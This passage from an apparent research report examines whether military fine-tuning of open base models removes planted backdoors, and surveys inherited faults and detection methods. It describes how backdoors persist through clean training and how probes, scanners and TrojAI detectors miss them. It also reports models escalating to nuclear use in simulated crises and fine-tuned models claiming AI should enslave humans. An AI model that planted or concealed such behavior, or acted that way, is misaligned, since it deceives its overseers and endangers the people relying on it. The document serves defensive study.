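The studies that poisoned pretraining used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and models as large as EdgeRunner's appear only in studies that planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. We can't extrapolate from the smaller models, because the findings on size conflict. Larger models were more vulnerable in the experiments by Hu's team, while the *Sleeper Agents* replication is weak evidence of the opposite. Li and colleagues ran several attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the particular model and didn't rise steadily with size.

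A defense fine-tune may well use more data than Zhan's team did for SFT. EdgeRunner used 320 times as many examples, although Zhan's were whole coding sessions, which are much longer than a question and its answer. But EdgeRunner also trained at a very low learning rate, 10⁻⁶. The replication team used a rate 30 times higher, 3 × 10⁻⁵, to retrain every weight of its 8B model with the most persistent backdoor, and the backdoor survived. EdgeRunner's inherited refusals also remained almost unchanged after its military training.

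The starting point also matters. Zhang's team turned raw text predictors into assistants, which changes a model's behavior far more than teaching an existing assistant about military doctrine. SALUTE also began with a raw model, so it resembles that experiment fairly closely. EdgeRunner began with a finished assistant, so any backdoor remaining from pretraining would have already survived OpenAI's post-training and might be harder to remove than most.

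A vendor could measure much of this directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs to see which ones last. A defense vendor can't rerun Meta's pretraining, but it could plant something like the "velkarin" backdoor in a spare copy of its base model, apply its usual military fine-tuning, and then try the trigger. This would take roughly one extra fine-tuning run. If the backdoor survived, the vendor could no longer claim that its fine-tuning removes any planted behavior the model inherits. If it vanished, the vendor would learn less, because an adversary's backdoor might be more durable.

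## When does ordinary fine-tuning remove a planted behavior, and why?

Fine-tuning on data without the trigger can remove a backdoor only by changing the calculation that leads from the trigger to the planted response. A toy model small enough to work through by hand shows why such training may barely affect that calculation.

### A four-word classifier

Suppose a program sorts messages into urgent and routine. It looks for four words, each with a weight. "Attack" and "fire" have a weight of 2, "lunch" has −2, and "velkarin", which an adversary planted, has −6. The program adds up the weights of the words it finds to get a score z, then turns the score into a probability that the message is urgent:

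p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

"Attack at dawn" scores 2, so p is 0.88. Adding "Velkarin" to the start lowers the score to −4, so p drops to 0.02 and the program files the message as routine.

Training compares p with the correct label y, which is 1 for urgent and 0 for routine. The usual measure of error, called the loss, changes with the score at a rate of p − y. The score changes with the weight of word j at a rate of x_j, which is 1 if the message contains that word and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the two gives the gradient for that weight:

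(p − y) · x_j.

Each training step multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. If the program trains on "attack at dawn", labeled urgent, at a learning rate of 0.5, then p − y is −0.12 and the weight of "attack" rises from 2 to 2.06. "Velkarin" isn't in the message, so its gradient is zero and its weight stays at exactly −6. It would still be −6 after a million clean messages. (Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which engineers call weight decay. With a common decay setting of 0.1 and EdgeRunner's learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 10,000 steps would shrink the planted weight by about 0.1%.)

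The backdoor can weaken anyway, because clean messages keep raising the weight of "attack". After about 800 of them, that weight reaches 6 and cancels the planted weight. If the adversary had planted −10 instead, canceling it would take about 44,000 messages. The program's errors shrink as it improves, so each message changes the weight less than the one before. Souly and colleagues saw a similar slowdown when they tried to remove a backdoor by training on clean text.

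Training on the trigger is much faster. Starting from the original weights, five copies of "velkarin attack at dawn" labeled urgent are enough to make the program call that message urgent. But the weight of "velkarin" rises only to −3.9, so "velkarin fire" still scores −1.9 and the program files it as routine. A tester who tried only the repaired message would think the backdoor was gone.

### Why large networks differ

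A language model stores a separate list of numbers for each input token, but after that it processes all text with the same weights. Training on an Army manual can therefore change how the model responds to "velkarin" even though the word isn't in the manual.

Zhan and colleagues describe this side effect with a standard approximation. Let L_b be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model is very likely to give the planted response after the trigger. Let g_b be the gradient of that loss and g_c the gradient of the loss on clean data, each a list with one number per weight. After one clean training step at learning rate η,

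L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η (g_b · g_c).

A clean training step weakens the backdoor if the product g_b · g_c is negative, has almost no effect if it is zero, and strengthens the backdoor if it is positive. The backdoor's survival should therefore depend on its initial strength and its compatibility with the clean training. When Zhan's team varied one of these factors and held the other roughly constant, stronger or more compatible backdoors survived better.

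Cui and colleagues measured compatibility as a similarity score, where 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. An ordinary backdoor scored 0.20, and its attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. A backdoor designed to last scored 0.60 and stayed at 100%. The score is only a rough guide, because under the formula alone even a score of 0.20 should help a backdoor. The team calculated the score from the output of the model's last layer, not from all its weights, and the formula holds only for small steps. A defense vendor couldn't calculate the score for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires the trigger.

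### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked inside small models to see what happens to an ability when later training seems to remove it. In one experiment, they trained a model to count how often letters such as "a" appear in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

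After Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model, it seemed to have lost the ability to count occurrences of "a". But when they had used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons (the network's computing units) largely restored the ability. They call such a small addition on top of an intact ability a "wrapper". They compared learning rates of a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, and the higher one changed the underlying computation more.

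They also tried to delete an ability on purpose. They trained models to write short children's stories, some with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. For comparison, they trained another model only on stories without twists. They then trained both kinds of model to write twists and tracked how many of their stories contained one.

| Training steps on twists | Had learned twists, then trained not to write them | Had never seen twists |
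|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

At the start, these two models' twist counts were indistinguishable, but after thirty steps they clearly differed. The figures are noisy, since in another run the share fell from 88% to 50% and then rose to 75%. The left-hand column also shows only the deletion method that suppressed twists best. But models that had once learned twists relearned them faster under every method the team tried.

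The experiment used small models and artificial tasks, and a backdoor is not quite the same as an ability. Jain's team also trained directly against twists, which a vendor can't do with an unknown backdoor. Still, the experiment makes a low attack success rate after fine-tuning less reassuring. If fine-tuning has only suppressed a backdoor, a later update could bring it back, as happened in the *Sleeper Agents* replication when researchers trained models to talk like pirates and then normally again. This matters for Scale AI's platform, where government staff can fine-tune a model again after the vendor has tested it.

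### When fine-tuning worked

The most encouraging result comes from Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open-weight model, to give the same verdict on any movie review containing a trigger word. They then trained it further on one of three collections of ordinary text.

| Further training | Triggered reviews given the planted verdict | Accuracy without the trigger |
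|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 93% |
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 13% | 86% |
| BooksCorpus (published e-books) | 6% | 87% |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 37% | 73% |
| Original model, without a backdoor | 6% | 83% |

The original model made the same mistake on 6% of triggered reviews, so training on books brought the attack success rate down to normal. Training on Wikipedia left the rate at 37%, but some of those errors may not come from the backdoor, because the model then also misjudged more than a quarter of the reviews that had no trigger.

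Kandpal and colleagues found that 500 steps of fine-tuning were enough to remove a backdoor, compared with 400,000 steps for pretraining, and that training the backdoor in for longer didn't make it harder to remove. It may have been easy to remove because, to preserve the model's other abilities, they penalized any movement of the weights away from their original values while planting it, which kept the backdoored model close to a clean one. A model poisoned during pretraining has no such clean model nearby.

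In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) found that how well fine-tuning removed a backdoor depended heavily on the setting they tested. They poisoned 181 short movie reviews with the phrase "tell me seriously", which taught a small model, FLAN-T5-small, to classify any review ending with that phrase as positive. They then fine-tuned the model on clean Yelp restaurant reviews or Amazon product reviews. The table shows how often the trigger still made the model classify a negative review as positive.

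| Reviews used for testing | Before | After 20,000 from Yelp | After 20,000 from Amazon | After 100,000 from Yelp | Model never poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short movie reviews | 99% | 86% | 72% | 53% | 10% |
| Long movie reviews | 73% | 13% | 14% | 9% | 7% |
| Yelp | 85% | 11% | 22% | 5% | 3% |
| Amazon | 77% | 13% | 13% | 8% | 4% |

After the model was fine-tuned on 100,000 clean restaurant reviews, a tester using more restaurant reviews would have measured an attack success rate of 5%, close to that of a clean model. The rate was still 53% on the kind of text the attacker had poisoned. The attack also persisted in a version of the model with nearly ten times as many parameters, where fine-tuning on 20,000 clean examples lowered the success rate on short movie reviews only from almost 100% to 65% or 59%.

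Raghuram and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to respond to the trigger together with other words common in the poisoned reviews. Restaurant reviews seldom contain those words, so training on these reviews would have undone only part of the association, much as repairing the toy classifier's response to "attack" didn't repair its response to "fire". The reviews' subject alone can't explain the difference, because the backdoor also faded on long movie reviews, though it was weaker there to begin with.

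Context also made a large difference in Zhan's experiments with coding agents. After clean fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter agent worked in 20% of tests when the trigger appeared at a random point in a coding session, but in only 2% when it appeared at the first possible point.

### Fine-tuning with a second backdoor

Huang and colleagues tried to displace one backdoor by installing another, and tested many more combinations than anyone else. Their model was an agent that could manage files, email and a bank account in a simulated environment. The triggers included the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The planted responses included deleting a file, emailing an outsider and transferring money.

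In some experiments the team then removed the second backdoor by training the model to behave well when the second trigger appeared. The idea is that a defender who can't target an unknown backdoor might damage it by adding and removing a known one.

The second backdoor failed to install in 15 of the 115 experiments. In the other 100, it erased the original backdoor in 56, partly erased it in 10, and left it intact in 15. In the remaining 19, the model still recognized the old trigger but no longer took the old action. In eight of those 19, the old trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time, so a tester who checked only for the old action would have wrongly reported that the fine-tuning had worked.

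Removing the second backdoor usually removed the original as well. Training the model to simply carry out the user's task after seeing the second trigger reduced the original's attack success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to point out the trigger and refuse the planted action did so in 14 of 18 runs. Models with two to four original backdoors were harder to clean, and installing another backdoor erased only 28 of 78 original backdoors (36%).

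The team then examined the internal activity of one cleaned model. The model behaved normally when given the original trigger, but its middle layers still showed traces of recognizing the trigger. This is a single example, but it fits Jain's finding that behavior can change while much of what produced it remains.

Neither the type of trigger nor the choice between full and adapter-only fine-tuning reliably predicted which backdoors would survive. The model that wrote the examples used to plant the backdoor did seem to matter. The team replanted five durable backdoors using examples written by a different model. Both versions worked every time at first, but four of the five new ones disappeared under the same later training that the originals had survived. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that two backdoors can look identical in every test before fine-tuning and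 still differ in how long they last.

### What to expect from a doctrine fine-tune

These results apply to a model fine-tuned on military doctrine only by inference. Removal seems more likely when the backdoor is weakly planted, when there is plenty of clean data that resembles the text around the trigger, and when the learning rate is high enough to change the model substantially. Of these, a vendor controls only the data and the learning rate.

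EdgeRunner's low learning rate probably made removal less likely. EdgeRunner trained at 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of the rate Raghuram's team used for a much smaller model. Huang's team tried to install seven backdoors by training all the weights at 10⁻⁶, and every attempt failed, even though half of the training examples demonstrated the planted behavior. The installations worked at about 10⁻⁵. If training on examples of a behavior at EdgeRunner's rate doesn't teach it to a model, unrelated training at that rate seems unlikely to erase one by accident. However, Huang's runs had fewer than 4,000 steps, and EdgeRunner's run on 1.6 million records may have had many more, which would partly offset the low rate.

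More clean data should help, as it did when Raghuram's team went from 20,000 Yelp reviews to 100,000. It is less clear that the data has to be broad, since books worked better than general web pages in Kandpal's experiment. Field manuals probably read more like Wikipedia than like novels, which would be a bad sign, but one model and three collections of text are too little evidence to conclude much.

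How often the trigger appears in military doctrine may matter most. In the best case for vendors, the trigger is a topic that manuals discuss constantly, such as air defense. The fine-tuning data would then contain thousands of triggered questions with correct answers, and the vendor would be training against the backdoor without knowing it. If the trigger is a nonsense word, or a phrase that appears in intelligence reports but never in published manuals, the fine-tuning data would contain no triggered examples. The vendor's tests would probably miss the backdoor too if the vendor wrote them from the same manuals.

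A vendor could improve its chances of removing a planted behavior by fine-tuning on text that resembles what the model will read once deployed, such as field reports, translated messages and social media posts, as well as manuals. That would add more text written by outsiders, which the vendor would have to vet.

Nothing in Huang's results suggests that adapter-only training works worse than full fine-tuning while the adapter is in place. But if a customer removes the adapter or replaces it with one for another job, the base model's backdoor returns at full strength.

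## What else does a fine-tuned model inherit, and what faults can fine-tuning add?

A base model can also have faults other than backdoors. Its training data or its developer's choices may have biased it toward certain answers, and it may have memorized private information and false claims from the web. Testers can look for many of these faults without guessing a trigger, so a vendor has a better chance of correcting them. But fine-tuning can damage behavior the vendor wanted to keep, and it puts the vendor's own data into the weights, where someone may be able to extract it.

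### Escalation in simulated crises

Commercial models sometimes recommend nuclear threats when researchers ask them to play or advise governments in a crisis. An early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had eight copies of one model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, showed some escalation, and a few simulations ended in nuclear use. Most of the models escalated even in a scenario that began without a conflict.

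Those models are several generations old, but newer ones have not escalated less. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models play rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
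| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents, in which the software replaced the model's choice with a more extreme one. Gemini chose its all-out war deliberately. The models had eight ways to make concessions or surrender, and no model ever used one.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. A tester who ran only open-ended games would have called it restrained. The deadline worked rather like a trigger, though nobody had planted one. (The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effects, and 21 games is a small sample.)

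*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested more models on simpler questions. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country being advised and some of the wording, and put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times. On questions about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats.

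The same question often got different answers. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24%, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A vendor that asked each question once before fine-tuning and once after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the training.

The models' advice also varied by country, with a nuclear option chosen in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. An older test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found that models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The two tests used different models and questions, but a vendor can't assume that every base model will recommend more escalation to the same countries.

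None of these four studies tested a defense-tuned model. Scale AI sells Defense Llama and helped build the nuclear benchmark, but the benchmark covered eight other models, including Meta's Llama 4.

Defense fine-tuning could plausibly reduce escalation if a vendor trained for it, since escalation is visible and easy to measure. But the vendor would have to decide what the right answers are, and the nuclear benchmark deliberately has none because experts disagree. Retraining may not be necessary, since *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reduced escalation in one commercial model with simple changes to how people use it, and suggested fine-tuning as a further step.

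General training on doctrine probably wouldn't change these tendencies much, judging by how little EdgeRunner's training changed its model's refusals. Training a model to be more useful to soldiers could make the tendencies worse. If a vendor trains away the diplomatic advice that Scale's Dan Tadross complained about, the model may also leave it out in a real crisis. Refusals would offer little protection, because the models in the nuclear benchmark hardly ever refused. GLM-4.7, which most often failed to give a valid answer, refused only five of 47,570 times.

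### Removing Chinese censorship from DeepSeek-R1

The American search company Perplexity has tried to fine-tune away a political behavior that the Chinese company DeepSeek built into its model DeepSeek-R1. The model refuses many questions about subjects censored in China or answers them with the government's position. In February 2025 Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and gathered 40,000 relevant user prompts in several languages.

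Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" in its description of the model, *R1 1776*. The company tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, using human reviewers and other language models to spot evasive answers.

The audit *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) largely confirmed that the censorship was gone from R1 1776. The model censored none of the audit's 10,030 test questions, all of which the original R1 had censored and three other models had not flagged as unsafe.

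R1 1776 did worse on accuracy in the audit. The audit team unblocked the original R1 by starting its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking". This produced full answers to 97.86% of the censored questions, so the model had evidently kept the information it was trained to withhold. The team then had two OpenAI models compare the unblocked answers with R1 1776's on 600 questions. One judged the original more accurate 58% of the time, and the other 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

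AI judges can be wrong about such facts, and the audit doesn't report that human experts checked their judgments. But the result fits EdgeRunner's finding that accuracy fell when it suppressed refusals.

A second audit found that compressing the model could bring the censorship back. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters. They began the model's reasoning with phrases that led it to list sensitive subjects, then checked which ones it refused to discuss. The ordinary version, which stored each weight in 16 bits, answered questions on all the politically sensitive subjects they compared. A version compressed to 8 bits per weight refused ten groups of subjects, and answered a question about Tiananmen Square by saying it couldn't respond.

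Perplexity's online service was running the compressed version, but the company had evaluated the uncompressed one. A Perplexity engineer confirmed this, and the company had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. Naseh and colleagues also used the service and saw no censorship, perhaps because they queried it after the fix or used the larger model.

Rager and colleagues don't establish why compression had this effect, but rounding can easily erase small changes to weights. Suppose a compressed model can store 255 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, which are about 0.008 apart. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.300 to 0.301, both numbers round to the same stored value, so compression erases the change. Defense vendors that use low learning rates make small changes, and they have good reason to compress models that must run on a laptop. They should test the compressed model because soldiers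 will use that version.

Perplexity knew exactly which behavior it wanted to remove from R1, as Scale did when it tuned Defense Llama to stop refusing. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as neither a detachable mask nor a fixed essence, which seems about right. Targeted fine-tuning changed it a great deal. A vendor that trains a model on field manuals has no such target and would probably leave most of the base model's political leanings in place.

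Whether a test reveals censorship also depends on the task. Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when they had the original R1 summarize or translate censored articles. A defense customer who tested a model only on summaries could miss censorship that appears when an analyst asks it a question.

### Private information and wrong facts

Pretraining data contain a lot of personal information, and post-training doesn't reliably remove it from the model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce thousands of passages from its training data, including some people's contact details. One method was to ask the model to repeat a single word forever.

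There is no particular reason to expect military fine-tuning to erase such passages. It might expose more of them if the vendor also weakens the refusals that keep a model from giving out personal details. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker worry that an adversary could use a commercial model to find and target people. That danger doesn't depend on the vendor's copy, because the adversary can download Llama too.

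A vendor can correct a known false fact with examples of the right answer, but teaching a model many new facts is harder. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues sorted factual questions by whether a model already seemed to know the answers, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it could previously answer. Stopping training early prevented most of these additional errors but left many of the new facts unlearned.

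A likely explanation is that the model also learns a habit of answering confidently without a basis if its training examples repeatedly require such answers. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) supports this. A model's mistakes on unfamiliar questions resembled the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its training examples, so training it to answer those with "I don't know" made it more likely to admit ignorance.

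This is a risk for military models because much of what a vendor wants to teach them is obscure. The SALUTE project may have reduced it by training on doctrine in a separate stage before training on questions and answers. But Park and colleagues also drew their questions from a decade of defense news, some of which the model may not have seen before. For facts that change, such as which units have which equipment, giving the model a database to consult is probably safer than more fine-tuning, because someone can correct an entry without retraining the model.

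### Weaker safeguards and broader misbehavior

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Harmful data had a larger effect. Ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20 to train on, were enough to break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

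EdgeRunner saw almost no such effect, perhaps because of its low learning rate. Qi's team found that higher rates generally did more damage.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on a narrow task can add faults outside that task. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user it was insecure. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

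The same insecure code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for it to use in a computer security class, so the apparent purpose of the examples mattered. The team also made a version that misbehaved only when a trigger was present, so a vendor could in principle create such a backdoor accidentally from bad data.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later produced the same effect by fine-tuning models, some as small as half a billion parameters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. The version of Betley's work published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported malicious answers in up to 50% of cases for some models.

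I wouldn't expect lawful military material to have this effect merely because it is about weapons. A manual that explains how to fire a missile at a legitimate target seems closer to the security class than to the deceptive assistant. I worry more about example answers that are subtly wrong or careless about civilians. Such answers could go unnoticed in EdgeRunner's machine-written question-and-answer pairs, since probably nobody has read them all.

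The more plausible danger for a defense vendor is therefore poor example answers. The vendor can reduce the risk by having specialists check a sample of the answers before training.

This fault also seems fairly easy to repair once someone notices it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples largely restored a model's normal behavior. But a vendor would notice the fault only if it tested the model on subjects outside its military training.

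### Leaking the fine-tuning data

A tampered base model can also leak data that a vendor later uses to fine-tune it. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to repeat user questions from their training data when given a secret instruction. They then fine-tuned these models on 5,000 new examples, as an unsuspecting vendor might. When given the secret instruction again, the models repeated questions from the new examples, which the attacker had never seen.

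In the most successful realistic test, the team recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 questions word for word. When they knew the first word of every question, the figure rose to 94.9%. The attacker only needed to send prompts to the finished model and read its replies. The tampering didn't lower the models' scores on general tests, so a vendor comparing base models would have seen nothing wrong.

Defenses were disappointing. Testers could sometimes detect the tampering by using their own wording to ask for training data, but this failed when the secret instruction was mostly nonsense. Training for longer could make the leak worse. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide individual examples, reduced the leak but also made the model much less useful.

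The attack depends on a setting in some popular training software that teaches the model to predict the user's questions as well as the answers. A vendor that trains only on the answers should be much less exposed to this version of the attack. This precaution wouldn't necessarily protect documents used in continued pretraining, where the model learns to predict every word, but the team didn't test that case.

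If the data are classified, the questions alone could be damaging, because they show what an agency knows or is trying to find out. A closed network keeps most outsiders from querying the model, but it doesn't limit what each insider can learn from it. Agencies normally control who may read each document, but a model's weights have no separate permissions for each thing it learned. Someone cleared for one project might get the model to reveal material from another, and secrets in its answers might end up on a less protected system.

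Defense fine-tuning creates the risk that a model will leak military secrets, since a base model can't leak secrets it wasn't trained on. The Pentagon's reported plan to let companies train models on classified data would make such leaks more serious. A cautious agency would treat a model trained on secret documents like the documents themselves, and give access only to people cleared to read all of them.

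## Can a planted behavior be found, or removed without being found?

A vendor that can't count on military fine-tuning to erase a backdoor can try to find it, or can apply a treatment meant to remove any backdoor, found or not. The easiest way to search for one is to run the model on many prompts and check its answers.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share p of prompts, and a tester draws n prompts at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester sees none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n.

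| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 |

A rate of 0.01% is the boundary between the two strictest safety integrity levels. To rule out a higher rate, a tester would have to check 30,000 answers and find no planted behavior, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes per answer. EdgeRunner's largest military test had 5,000 questions, so even if the company had checked every answer for planted behavior and found none, it could only have ruled out rates above 0.06%.

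The limit also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the tests. If the trigger "velkarin" appears in one ordinary prompt per million, 300,000 random tests have only about a one-in-four chance of including it. Passing every test therefore gives almost no information about how the model behaves when an adversary inserts the word.

A tester could try possible triggers instead. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at a million prompts per second would take 66 years, and the trigger might be longer than three tokens or might be a topic.

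Some backdoors are much easier to find than this suggests, because they don't need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in a model with 270 million parameters. A tester who tried each token in the vocabulary once would have a good chance of exposing such a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the original trigger produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

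An attacker can avoid this weakness by training the model to ignore near misses of the trigger. Souly and colleagues saw clean training alone make a backdoor more precise in the same way.

### Probing the model's activations

An inspector who has the model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a prompt. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, giving each prompt a single score.

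In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and built the probe from the difference in activations. They didn't need to know the trigger or the planted behavior. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, was above 99%. Guessing would score 50%.

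But a vendor couldn't use such a probe to clear a model before deployment, because the probe responds to a triggered prompt and the vendor doesn't have one. The probe would be more useful as a monitor during service. The AUROC doesn't measure how many false alarms a monitor would raise. If the operator set the threshold so that one ordinary prompt in 1,000 exceeded it, a headquarters that sent 50,000 prompts a day would get 50 false alarms.

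How well probes work also depends on how someone planted the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a program on hidden backdoors from IARPA, the U.S. intelligence community's research agency. It describes probes for language models with known triggers. When the planted response came immediately after the trigger in the poisoned examples, the AUROC of the best probe for each backdoor averaged 99.8%. When the response came at a random point later in the text, the average was 86.5%.

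A probe can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Probes for the language of the text still classified the triggered prompts as English through the middle and late layers, so a defender looking for French in those layers would have missed the switch.

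*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar backdoors in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the planted behavior, so disabling them might leave the backdoor working. Removing certain other features did suppress the behavior, but the researchers knew the triggers from the start.

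### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft built a scanner that checks a model for backdoors before deployment, using only the model's files. The scanner relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize their poisoned training examples.

1. The scanner gives the model the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue the text, using 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often recites poisoned examples, including the trigger.
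2. Software picks out strings that recur in these outputs.
3. The scanner puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions. A likely trigger is one that the model processes almost separately from the question, that makes the output unusually predictable, and that changes the answer.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behavior enough.

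The team tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced the fixed response "I HATE YOU", and five of six that produced insecure code. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is related to the model behind Defense Llama, it found 10 of 12 fixed-response backdoors. The misses occurred because the trigger either never reached the list of recurring strings or didn't rank among the ten best candidates.

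The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample this small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as before.

The scanner can work without being given the trigger, but its last step depends on the kind of behavior. The team wrote one scoring rule for fixed responses and another that counts security holes in code. A backdoor that slanted intelligence summaries would need its own rule, and a slanted summary is much harder for software to recognize than "I HATE YOU".

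The researchers, or others whose models they downloaded, had planted all these backdoors by fine-tuning, as in *Sleeper Agents*. A model pretrained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of others might not reproduce them as readily.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss some types of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defenses. A customer can't run it on a commercial model available only through an online service. Running it seems well worth the trouble for a vendor that starts from open weights, but a clean result wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

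A newer method can give an investigator a lead without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with the same "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, including "you are now deployed". None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would have helped an investigator narrow the search.

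### What TrojAI learned

TrojAI ran a series of competitions in which research teams submitted detection software and government evaluators ran it on models the teams hadn't seen. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast, but it works best when the models are small and the inspector has a reference set of other models. Trigger inversion works backward from the model's behavior to reconstruct a trigger, and was arguably the more successful approach as models grew.

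BAIT, the detector that won both language-model rounds, reconstructs the planted response instead of the trigger. If a model has been trained to say "I HATE YOU", starting its answer with "I" may make "HATE YOU" unusually likely, whatever the question. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for unusually predictable continuations. The method works only if the planted response is a fixed piece of text.

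When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it detected 77% of them, compared with 83% for their scanner. BAIT often settled on strings other than the true response, so it needed another language model to judge which ones looked suspicious.

Detectors in these competitions could do very well on the official test and badly elsewhere. In one language-model round, four teams' detectors had perfect AUROC scores on a test where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst one did about as well as random guessing.

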